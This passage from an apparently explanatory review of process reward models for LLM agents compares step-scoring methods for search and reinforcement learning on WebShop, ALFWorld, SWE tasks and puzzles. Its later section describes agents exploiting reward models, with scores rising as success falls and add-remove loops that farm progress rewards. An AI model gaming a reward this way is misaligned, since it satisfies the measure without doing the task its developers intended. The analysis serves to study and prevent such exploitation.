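| One attempt | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Best of 4 actions at each turn | 26.8 | 27.2 |
| Best of 5 attempts | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Best of 10 attempts | 31.3 | Not tested |
| Both, with 5 attempts | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Both, with 10 attempts | 41.7 | Not tested |

Zainullina and colleagues choose among attempts by the score of the last action, which predicts the attempt's result. An outcome model could make the same prediction, so the clearest evidence for step scores is the gain from using them to choose actions, which was 10.6 points for the Qwen agent and 5.2 for GPT-4o.

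For the Qwen agent, choosing among four actions at each turn worked about as well as choosing among five attempts, and it took one container instead of five. It probably also used less compute, because in long attempts most of the agent's compute goes to reading the history, which the four candidates share. However, the scorer adds to the compute because it has to score all four actions every turn.

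GPT-4o gained much more from choosing among attempts than from search. The scorer was not trained on GPT-4o's attempts, and its scores hardly rose midway through successful ones. The scores still distinguished success from failure by the end of an attempt. An unfamiliar agent's intermediate steps therefore seem harder to score than its finished work.

Combining the methods gave the best results but used the most computation. With five attempts and four candidate actions per turn, the Qwen agent solved 36.5% of the tasks, compared with 31.3% with ten ordinary attempts. It also generated about twice as many actions, about 20 per turn across all attempts instead of 10. A comparison with 20 ordinary attempts would show how much of the gain came from generating more actions.

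Having the scorer choose each action also let the agent solve more tasks. It succeeded at least once in five attempts on 46.4% of the tasks, compared with 33.6% for ordinary attempts. Even a perfect choice among the ordinary attempts would therefore have solved only 33.6% of the tasks, less than the combined method's 36.5%.

The quality of the scorer limited these gains. Scorers built on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters raised the Qwen agent's result only to 20.2–21.0%. With the large scorer, using more than eight candidates per turn did not help further. Failed attempts also got higher scores when they were guided than when they were not, which suggests the agent was choosing actions the scorer overrated. Snell and colleagues saw the same problem with beam search in math.

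The discount on later success also affected the results. A stronger discount made attempts shorter and less successful. Zainullina and colleagues found that a weaker discount kept the agent from missing steps such as reproducing a bug or running tests, which bring no immediate reward.

The Qwen agent solved 40.8% of the full benchmark with 15 attempts and eight candidates per turn, a record in 2025 for systems with open weights. *SWE-Gym* (2024) had reached 32.0% by choosing among 32 attempts without scoring individual actions. The two systems used different agents and training data, so not all of the difference comes from the search method.

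### Beam search on WebShop and math

Xi and colleagues used the same beam search and 3-billion-parameter base model on agent tasks and on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The search kept eight unfinished attempts and generated eight actions from each. The table compares an outcome model with PRMs trained on different step labels. BabyAI is the grid world from earlier, and in TextCraft the agent makes objects by combining materials. The BabyAI figures are average rewards, and the others are percentages of tasks solved.

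| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 | 72.9 |
| PRM, final result as every step's label | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 | 71.2 |
| PRM, labels from sampled continuations | 70.5 | 88.3 | Not tested | 70.1 |
| PRM, temporal-difference labels | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 | 73.4 |

The last PRM, which is Xi and colleagues' own, beat the outcome model by 19.0 points on WebShop but by only 0.5 on math. The WebShop test has just 100 tasks, so the difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points. A 19-point lead is still unlikely to be due to chance, and the PRM also led on the other two agent tasks.

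A comparison with GSM8K is weak evidence that step scores help agents much more than they help with math, because GSM8K doesn't represent math well here. In earlier work on choosing among finished solutions, PRMs had only a small advantage on GSM8K's short problems and a larger one on the harder MATH problems.

Scoring each step does not by itself explain the gap either. The PRM that used the final result as the label for every step did slightly worse than the outcome model on WebShop. Sampled continuations gave a better estimate of each step's value there, and that helped, but on GSM8K the PRM trained on sampled continuations did worse than the outcome model.

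The outcome model was also at a disadvantage in beam search because it learned from finished attempts, while beam search needs scores for unfinished ones. This seems to have hurt it little on GSM8K, but on WebShop a larger search could make its results worse. With a 0.5-billion-parameter agent, its result fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the beam grew from two attempts with two candidates each to eight with eight, while Xi and colleagues' PRM rose from 30.5% to 62.5%. The PRM also did better at choosing among finished attempts, where the outcome model doesn't have this disadvantage. Xi and colleagues estimate that their PRM was more than eight times as compute-efficient as the other scorers on the agent tasks.

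To assess whether beam search is worth using, the next table compares each beam search with choosing among finished attempts when the agent writes about the same number of actions. Both methods use Xi and colleagues' PRM.

| Tasks | Best of 16 attempts | Beam, 4 × 4 | Best of 64 attempts | Beam, 8 × 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | 69.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 91.4 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
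| GSM8K | 72.4 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 73.4 |

Beam search was slightly better on WebShop and slightly worse on BabyAI and math, so the results do not separate agent tasks from math. For an agent, beam search mainly reduces the number of actions taken in the environment, because only the actions it keeps have to be executed. But it needs copies of the state and a score for every candidate at every turn.

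Xia and colleagues also found only a modest benefit. Choosing among five finished attempts gave an average score of 61.5 over their nine task sets, and beam search with five attempts and five candidates from each raised it to 63.3. With beam search, the agent had to write about five times as many actions, and it did worse on four of the nine sets.

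## Do step scores improve reinforcement learning of agents?

GRPO, the starting point for most experiments in this area, gives every step of an attempt the same credit. When an agent completes a household task, an idle look around the room earns as much credit as finding the missing object. If every attempt at a task fails, the rewards are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about that task.

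This happens often early in training. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter agent attempted each task eight times. In the first round, all eight attempts failed for 9 of 16 tasks in ALFWorld and for 14 of 16 in WebShop. The untrained agent succeeded on 7.6% of ALFWorld tasks. At that rate, the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.924⁸, or 53%, which roughly matches the 9 of 16 observed.

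### How a step score enters the advantage

Fan, Zheng and colleagues call their method DM-PRM. A judge gives each step a score *p* between 0 and 1, and the advantage of step *k* in attempt *i* becomes

$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{\text{GRPO}}+w\,\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores in all the attempts at the task, and *w* sets the weight of the step credit. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences between scores from turning into large credits.

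Suppose an agent tries twice to put a clean mug on a shelf, and *w* is 1. The eight invented scores below have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Attempt | Step | Score | Step credit | GRPO advantage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Takes the mug | 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Succeeds | Looks around | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Succeeds | Washes the mug | 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
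| Succeeds | Puts it on the shelf | 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Fails | Takes the mug | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fails | Looks around | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Fails | Looks around again | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Fails | Puts the dirty mug on the shelf | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

GRPO alone would penalize the agent for taking the mug in the failed attempt and reward it for looking around in the successful one. The step credit cancels that penalty and that reward. If both attempts had failed, the GRPO column would contain only zeros, and the agent would learn only from the step credit.

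*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO with step rewards in which each step receives its own score and the scores of the steps after it. In DM-PRM, a step receives only its own score, so the judge has to recognise a step whose benefit comes later. iStar adds its learned step rewards to the advantage in a similar way.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step scores

One of the most influential training efforts in math used no PRM. DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, with GRPO and simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. The technical report lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because models' labels were not good enough and human labeling does not scale. And a policy will exploit a learned PRM's mistakes, while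 retraining the PRM takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still thought PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Later work is divided. Feng and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems also makes a model better at locating errors, which supports DeepSeek's position. PRIME, one of the baselines in the iStar experiments, addresses the objections about labels and retraining by using final results to update its PRM while the policy trains.

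Defining a step is much less of a problem for agents. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that work in a graphical interface already comes in discrete clicks and keystrokes. The other two objections remain, and an agent's steps are often harder to judge than lines of algebra. But agents have more to gain from step scores, because each extra attempt takes up an environment as well as computing time.

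### Training on PRM scores alone

In each round, Choudhury's agent wrote two responses in the same state, and a newly trained PRM ranked them. Training then made the higher-ranked response more likely. The agent never received the final result directly as a reward.

Over three rounds, success in ALFWorld rose from 64.9% to 88.1%, and the average number of actions fell from 14.9 to 12.7. The gains came after about 150 training steps in the first round, but within the first 150 in the second. Choudhury suggests that the second PRM was a better guide because it had learned from more successful attempts.

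This shows that an agent can learn from step scores, but not that it learns better from them than from final results. Choudhury compares the trained agent mostly with larger models that had no training on the task, such as GPT-4o at 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 76.1%. An agent trained with GRPO on the same games would have been a more informative baseline.

### Adding step votes to the final result

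Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, use a language model as the judge. It votes on each step three times, with +1 for progress and −1 for an error or no progress. The reward for step *i* is

$$R_i=O+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}S_{i,j}$$

where *O* is +1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails, *S* is a vote, and λ is normally 1. Training compares this reward with the rewards for the same step number in the other attempts.

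With λ = 1, a step in a successful attempt gets between 0 and 2, and a step in a failed one gets between −2 and 0. The votes can therefore rank steps among the successes and among the failures, but they can never put a step from a failed attempt above one from a successful attempt. Comparing steps by their number is crude, since by the fifth step one attempt may be at the fridge and another at the sink.

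The next table shows success rates on ALFWorld and OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer. The judge can also learn during training, by receiving a higher reward for votes that agree with the combined reward. In the last row, a language model also rewrites tasks that are too easy or too hard.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | OSWorld, familiar | OSWorld, unfamiliar |
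| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0 | 44.9 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
| Result and votes, fixed judge | 51.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 19.8 |
| Judge also learns | 55.6 | 61.8 | 49.6 | 20.0 |
| Tasks also change | 60.2 | 63.6 | 52.1 | 21.3 |

All three training methods include both the final result and the votes, so these figures do not show what the votes contribute. The fixed judge may have contributed little in ALFWorld, since its verdicts on steps matched those of a stronger model only 47.0% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. After training in the full system, the judge matched the stronger model 56.4% of the time.

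Varying λ in ALFWorld gives better evidence. The agent averaged 48.0% over three runs with λ at 1/4, where the final result dominates, 54.1% with λ at 1, and 53.3% with λ at 4. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' training curves, the combined reward also beats the final result alone in both environments. Rewarding the agent only with the trained judge's votes beat rewarding it only with the final result, too. But the judge had learned from final results, so they still influenced training indirectly.

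*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same reward and reports final scores with and without the step votes. An agent that calls tools while solving math problems scored 0.25 on AIME 2024 with step votes and 0.19 without them, a difference of about two of the competition's 30 problems. An agent that operates a desktop scored 0.33 with step votes and 0.31 without them, on tasks it had also trained on. These differences are too small to settle whether step votes improve training. Step votes also require extra hardware to run the judge.

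The judge in OpenClaw-RL reads the environment's response to the agent's action, a kind of feedback that a line of math doesn't get. Sometimes the response shows more than whether the action succeeded. For example, an error message may identify a missing argument. The judge can then write a hint, and training moves the agent towards what the same model would have written after reading the hint. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' training curves, adding hints worked better than using the final result alone or with step votes.

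### Scoring browser actions without executing them

PRO-CUA scores actions that the agent never carries out. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites and saves every page it reaches. Training then needs no browser. For each saved page, the agent writes several candidate actions. A judge uses the task, the history and a screenshot with the action's target marked to decide whether each action would help. GRPO then compares the candidates for that page.

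All the candidates start from the same page and history, so none gets credit for a promising situation or a lucky response. However, the judge has to predict what a click will do.

He et al. compared this judge with a rule that rewards a candidate action only if it matches the one the agent took in a successful attempt. To make the comparison fair, they used only pages from successful attempts to train the agent with either method. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, the untrained agent succeeded 27.5% of the time. Training with the rule raised this to 34.7%, with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 36.6%, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge to 36.8%. The judges' lead of about two points over the rule could be chance, since the test has only a few hundred tasks.

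The judge has a larger advantage when it can also use failed attempts, for which the rule has no reference action. The next table compares the full method with the rule and with imitating successful attempts.

| Agent | Test | Untrained | Imitation | Rule | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | WebVoyager | 27.5 | 29.7 | 34.7 | 42.4 |
| 4B | Mind2Web-Live | 18.1 | 26.4 | 27.8 | 34.7 |
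| 4B | Online-Mind2Web | 16.7 | 23.7 | 29.9 | 28.8 |
| 8B | WebVoyager | 25.6 | 31.8 | 33.8 | 43.2 |
| 8B | Mind2Web-Live | 20.8 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 30.6 |
| 8B | Online-Mind2Web | 12.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 28.2 |

Learning from failed attempts as well as successful ones raised the 4B agent's success rate on WebVoyager from 36.6% to 42.4%. Some of this gain may come from having more training data, but getting more data from the same attempts is a real benefit. The advantage over the rule is smallest on Online-Mind2Web, where the 4B agent did slightly worse with the judge. He and colleagues derived their training tasks from WebVoyager, which probably explains why the method works best there. They do not compare the method with GRPO on whole attempts.

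The GPT-5-mini judge approved about half of the candidates and the small judge approved over 70%, yet the agents trained with them did equally well. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each page, so a judge can be too lenient overall and still be useful, as long as it gives better candidates higher rewards.

### An untrained judge

DM-PRM gives the clearest comparison with GRPO and the largest gains. Its judge is Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Fan, Zheng and colleagues used it unmodified, without step labels, and asked it whether each step had made progress towards completing the task.

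Each ALFWorld agent was trained three times, on the same sequences of games. With GRPO, the agent succeeded in 66.3% of episodes in rooms it had seen in training and 63.7% in new rooms. Adding DM-PRM raised these rates to 90.0% and 92.9%. On WebShop, it raised the success rate from 59.1% to 72.2%.

The judge could tell steps apart even when every attempt at a task had failed. In the nine ALFWorld tasks where this happened in the first round, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in 21% of all steps, but in 93% of the tenth of steps with the highest credit. Training with DM-PRM accordingly led the agent to go mostly to new places, whereas after GRPO it revisited places three times as often as it went to new ones.

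The judge cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run and took under 2% of the training time. The whole run finished sooner than with GRPO because the agent soon needed fewer steps per episode.

One reason the gains are harder to interpret is that the question given to the judge includes advice about ALFWorld, which is to approve of opening places the agent has not searched yet and disapprove of pointless returns. So DM-PRM still requires someone to know what a good step looks like, even though it requires no step labels. Training another agent with a question only about progress would make the gains easier to interpret.

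The judge also sees the whole attempt, including whether it succeeded. This is legitimate in training, where the result is already known, and the scores mostly do not just repeat the result. In the first 25 rounds of one ALFWorld run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores, and the final result only 7%. Still, a judge that sees the result may give a sensible step a low score because the attempt failed through bad luck.

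The WebShop gain also needs correcting because 91% of the test goals in the usual software appear in training. With test goals kept out of training, DM-PRM raised success from 69.2% to 77.0%, in one run per method. Training on WebShop also required a lower weight for the step credit and comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, because scoring all steps together taught the agent to browse instead of buying.

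### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Individual steps can also get credit without a reward model. GiGPO (2025) finds states that several attempts at a task pass through, such as the same page of search results, and compares what happened after each visit. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes GiGPO as giving each visit a return *R* of 0 if the attempt fails and γ to the power of the remaining turns if it succeeds. GiGPO turns these returns into step advantages by applying GRPO's formula to all visits to the same state, instead of all attempts at the task. It then adds each step advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

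Suppose four attempts reach the same search results. Two open the page for the right kettle and succeed three and five turns later. The other two open the wrong page and fail. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the returns are 0.86, 0.77, 0 and 0, and the step advantages are +1.10, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00. The credit for opening the right page comes from how the attempts turned out, so it doesn't require a judge with knowledge of kettles.

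Math offers few such comparisons because two solutions to one problem rarely share their text beyond the first line or so, whereas two shopping agents often land on the same page. GiGPO finds these matches by ignoring history, so it treats an agent that has already checked the kettle's colour as being in the same state as one that has not, even though the first is more likely to succeed. Grouping by history as well would avoid this but leave fewer matches.

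Fan, Zheng and colleagues also ran GiGPO with the same agent, so comparing the results shows how much a judge adds. GraphGPO is a related method that builds a graph of the states the attempts visited. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
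| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

In ALFWorld's familiar rooms, DM-PRM improved on GRPO by 23.7 points, and GiGPO improved on it by 20.0 without a reward model. On WebShop, GiGPO's gain was about half of DM-PRM's. Adding the judge to GiGPO or GraphGPO raised results by a further 2 to 7 points. So most of the improvement over GRPO in ALFWorld comes from giving credit to individual steps in some form, and the judge contributes a smaller part.

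The judge's advantage is clearest early in training. GiGPO also learns nothing about a task when all attempts fail, since every return is zero. In Fan, Zheng and colleagues' validation tests, DM-PRM reached 80% success after 70 rounds and GiGPO after 120, while GRPO did not reach it within 150. At the end of training, however, GiGPO's agent was often quicker. GiGPO's discount rewards fast solutions, while DM-PRM rewards any step that seems useful. In familiar rooms, GiGPO's agent solved 62.9% of the tasks within ten steps, compared with 53.4% for DM-PRM's.

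### When same-state credit is mostly noise

The credit GiGPO gives a step depends on everything that happens after it. Wang, Wu and colleagues give an example from WebShop, where an agent correctly clicks the "three meat" flavour on the same product page in two attempts. In one, it buys the product and finishes in 8 steps. In the other, it goes back to browse and succeeds only after 23. GiGPO gives the same click an advantage of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

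AdaStep multiplies the step advantage in each state by a weight that reflects how much the choice of action seems to matter there:

$$w(s)=\frac{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\text{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_a[\text{Var}(R\mid s,a)]}$$

The numerator is the variation in average return between actions. The denominator is the numerator plus the variation among attempts that took the same action. The weight is therefore the share of the total variation that the action explains. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that this weight minimises the expected squared error of the step advantage, provided the returns are independent samples.

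The four returns from the kettle example give very different weights depending on which actions led to them.

| Returns after action A | Returns after action B | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.86 and 0.77 | 0 and 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.86 and 0 | 0.77 and 0 | 0.003 |

In the first row, the action determines the result, and AdaStep keeps nearly all the credit. In the second, both actions succeed half the time, so the credit is noise and AdaStep removes it. For the "three meat" click, the total advantages become 1.07 and 0.35, both positive.

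With a 7-billion-parameter agent, AdaStep raised GiGPO's success rate from 92.7% to 97.7% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop. Its calculation took about 1% longer than GiGPO's. Many states have too few visits to estimate the weight, and for these AdaStep leaves GiGPO's credit unchanged. Setting that credit to zero instead lowered ALFWorld success from 97.6% to 92.2%, so even uncertain step credit was apparently better than none.

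Another method, GACA, changes the balance between the two kinds of credit from step to step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the advantage as

$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A^{E}+\lambda_t A^{S}_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1)$$

where *A*ᴱ is the credit for the whole attempt, *A*ˢ is GiGPO's step advantage, and *c*ₜ measures how improbable the agent's response was compared with its other responses in that attempt. An improbable response suggests that the agent had real alternatives, so GACA relies more on the same-state comparison there.

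| Mix of credit | ALFWorld success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Whole attempt only | 85.94 |
| Same-state comparison only | 84.60 |
| Best fixed mix | 93.05 |
| GACA | 96.88 |
| GACA with *c* shuffled within each attempt | 88.54 |

The shuffled control keeps the same set of weights and changes only the steps they apply to, so it tests whether GACA puts more weight on step credit in the right places. It does not test whether that credit is correct, because it leaves the step advantages in place. Testing that would require giving each step another step's advantage.

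These differences are also less certain than they look, because GACA and its controls were each scored on the best checkpoint of a single training run. In Fan, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, three GiGPO runs on ALFWorld had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If GACA's runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 8.3-point drop from shuffling would be about twice that, while the 3.8-point lead over the best fixed mix could easily be due to chance.

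The row for whole-attempt credit, which is essentially GRPO, shows 85.94%, compared with the 66.3% that Fan, Zheng and colleagues obtained. This run used twice as many updates as theirs and selected the best checkpoint. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but part of the benefit of step credit may be faster learning rather than a higher limit.

### Exact step rewards

A judge's mistakes limit how much one can learn from these experiments about step scores themselves. Some puzzles avoid this problem, because an ordinary program can find the best actions. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, turn such programs into step rewards, in a method called VPR. An action earns +1 if the program would also choose it, 0 if it is legal but not among the program's choices, and −1 if it is illegal. (In Sudoku, a wrong entry also earns −1.)

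In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the program searches for the shortest solutions and accepts every move that begins one of them. In Minesweeper, it uses only what the player can see to compute the probability of a mine in each cell. If no move is certain, it accepts the least risky guess, which earns +1 even if it hits a mine.

The table shows the percentage of games that a 4-billion-parameter agent solved. VinePPO estimates the value of each step from sampled continuations, three per state in this experiment.

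| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| VPR | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| The program itself | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

Exact step rewards helped a great deal in all three games, although the methods used different amounts of computation. Sampled continuations did worse than no step credit, probably because the agent almost never won at first. When all three continuations fail after good and bad moves alike, every step gets a value of zero, so VinePPO has the same problem as GRPO.

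Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained models on math problems together with the three games. The model trained with VPR on the games averaged 52.8% on seven general reasoning benchmarks, compared with 51.3% for the model trained with GRPO on the games. The VPR model also scored highest of the compared models on ALFWorld and WebShop.

Most agent tasks have no program that can compute the best action. For τ²-bench, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model's choices instead and still improved on GRPO in held-out customer service tasks. This makes the step reward inexact, and it may penalise valid alternatives to the stronger model's choices.

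### Using step scores to choose what to practise

VPR also uses its scores to choose which actions the agent takes during training. At each state the agent writes four candidate actions. It trains on all four but carries out only one, chosen from those with the highest score. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of the four will be right 59% of the time. The agent would then make ten right moves in a row about once in 200 attempts, compared with about once in ten million without this selection. It therefore gets to practise late stages of a puzzle that it would otherwise hardly ever reach.

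VPR differs from GRPO in both steering and step rewards, so the results in the table do not show how much each contributes. PROVER uses its judge only to decide where to run more continuations.

RLAnything's judge also influences which tasks the agent practises. When the agent solves a task more than 80% or less than 20% of the time, a language model rewrites the task using the judge's comments on individual steps. In one case, the agent kept failing a desktop task because of two mistakes, and the rewritten task included tips about them. In another, an ALFWorld game was easy, and the rewritten task asked for an object that was harder to find.

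This makes GRPO's comparisons more useful. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, eight attempts include at least one success only about a third of the time. At 50%, they almost always include both successes and failures. Rewriting tasks raised success from 55.6% to 60.2% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and from 61.8% to 63.6% on unfamiliar ones. A misleading comment does less direct harm here than it would in a reward, because the system keeps a new task only if the agent's success rate on it moves in the intended direction and stays within the limits.

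### Small models and simulated tasks

Nearly all these experiments use agents with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most run in ALFWorld, WebShop or puzzles. The measured benefit of step scores is smaller or less certain in the most realistic settings, PRO-CUA's live websites and OSWorld's desktop.

ALFWorld is a poor test of what strong models still need to learn. Wang, Wu and colleagues prompted GLM-5.2, a large open model, without training it on the task, and it solved 96.4% of the familiar tasks. Step credit helped much smaller models reach a level that larger ones already have. On WebShop, however, GLM-5.2 succeeded only 23.5% of the time, while a trained agent with 4 billion parameters reached about 80%. Success in WebShop requires choosing exactly the right product and options, and training evidently teaches an agent how this particular shop works.

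Even among small models, the benefit varies from one model to another. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests on familiar ALFWorld tasks, GiGPO improved on GRPO by 10 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 12 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but gave no improvement for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

A stronger agent would benefit less from step scores on tasks it already solves about half the time, because eight attempts would nearly always include both successes and failures. Step scores could still speed up learning by showing which steps mattered. On longer and harder tasks, all attempts may fail again, so a judge's step scores would help more, although judges are least reliable on long attempts.

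## How does training on step scores go wrong, and what prevents it?

When an agent uses a PRM to choose among candidates, one wrong score causes at most one bad choice. But when the agent is trained on the PRM's scores, it learns to repeat whatever the PRM overrates. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for leaving PRMs out of R1. Training can go wrong even with accurate scores if the algorithm adds them up or compares them incorrectly.

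### Rising scores and falling success

In one of Choudhury's ALFWorld runs, the agent trained on scores from a PRM that had learned from 10,000 attempts. The agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, even though the average step score on validation data kept rising.

Choudhury names two possible causes of this over-optimisation. The agent may drift away from the kind of attempts the PRM was trained on, or the PRM may have been trained on too few attempts. The small dataset is the more likely cause because the training objective already penalised drift, although a penalty only limits drift.

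He also trained several PRMs on separate parts of the data, but their scores all rose too. This is not very surprising, since every part came from the same earlier policy. If that policy rarely tried some action, each PRM's training data contains few examples of how it turns out, and they may all overrate it.

Retraining the PRM on new attempts helps because those attempts show the results of the actions it overrated. Suppose a PRM overrates opening the fridge. The agent learns to open it in every task and fails more often, and the next PRM learns from those failures. In Choudhury's main experiment, success levelled off in each round and rose again with a new PRM.

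Measuring actual success would reveal whether a model is exploiting the process reward model (PRM), but for an agent each measurement takes a complete run in the environment. If a program can check the results, they can also be part of the reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models on math with a PRM and found that adding just 10% of rewards from checked answers reduced exploitation of the PRM and gave their best model.

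Developers cannot retrain a commercial judge such as the one in DM-PRM. Fan, Zheng and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in the first 25 rounds of an ALFWorld run and found that failed attempts almost never had a higher average step score than the median successful attempt. This is mildly reassuring, but the judge knew how each attempt had ended, and they checked only the first sixth of training.

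### Paying twice for the same progress

An agent can exploit even a perfect measure of progress if it can earn the same reward repeatedly. Suppose a shopping task is 20% complete before the agent puts the right kettle in the basket and 60% complete afterwards. The agent can add the kettle, remove it and add it again. The table shows what it earns under three reward rules.

| Reward | Adding the kettle | Removing it | Ten loops |
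| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The level of progress after each action | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Increases in progress only | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Every change in progress | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The last rule is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A function Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state, and moving from *s* to *s*′ earns an additional reward of

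$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole attempt of *T* actions, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If every attempt ends in a state with potential 0, the added reward totals −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the agent does. It can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

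Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, tested this kind of reward on agents that look through a series of images, use tools such as text recognition, and save notes for later. Each task is a graph of subgoals. A program counts a subgoal as complete only if the agent has valid evidence for it and has completed all the subgoals it depends on. The potential is the share of completed subgoals, plus some partial credit for retrieving the right notes. The reward for an action is

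$$r_t=\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}-\frac{e_t}{|V|}$$

where *e*ₜ is 1 if the action was an error and 0 otherwise, and |*V*| is the number of subgoals. An error therefore costs as much as an average subgoal earns.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 3-billion-parameter agent completed with valid evidence for every subgoal. The middle row shows the result of keeping only the penalty for errors.

| Progress reward | 500 test tasks | 200 further tasks |
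| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of progress | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| None | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Change in progress | 25.8 | 15.5 |

Rewarding the level did slightly worse than giving no progress reward. On the 500 tasks, the difference between rewarding the level and rewarding the change has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points. This interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs.

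Chen, Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the level rule rewarding the agent again for subgoals it loses and regains. A simpler explanation may be that the level rule reinforces idle actions even without such loops. In their algorithm, the sign of an action's own reward largely decides whether the action becomes more or less likely. If an agent that has completed 60% of a task does something valid but useless, it earns +0.6 under the level rule and 0 under the change rule.

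The guarantee about the best policy does not strictly apply here, because the final potential is not fixed and there is no separate reward for success. An agent could earn more by reliably finishing 80% of a task than by taking a risk to finish all of it. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with the method still completed 60.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 48.5% for GRPO with final-answer rewards. Using the progress reward but giving every action in an attempt the same credit reached 54.0%, and crediting actions individually but with only a final reward reached 53.5%. The progress rewards came from a program that knew the expected evidence, so a learned PRM might do worse.

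DM-PRM's step credit is not potential-based shaping, and Fan, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can change what the agent ends up learning. To guard against loops, they have the judge read the history. In the first round of training, going to a new place in ALFWorld scored 0.48 on average. Returning to an old one scored 0.14, close to the average of 0.15 for all steps, so revisiting places earned almost no credit.

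### Comparing unlike actions

Correct scores can also discourage the action that completes a task. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge correctly gives most of its purchases low scores. Searching is nearly always reasonable, so it scores well. The table shows Fan, Zheng and colleagues' average scores before training. The last column shows each score minus the average for all steps in that environment.

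| Environment | Kind of step | Average score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | Search | 0.46 | +0.26 |
| WebShop | Open a product | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| WebShop | Select an option | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| WebShop | Buy | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| ALFWorld | Take an object | 0.37 | +0.22 |
| ALFWorld | Go to a place | 0.26 | +0.11 |
| ALFWorld | Look or examine | 0.09 | −0.06 |

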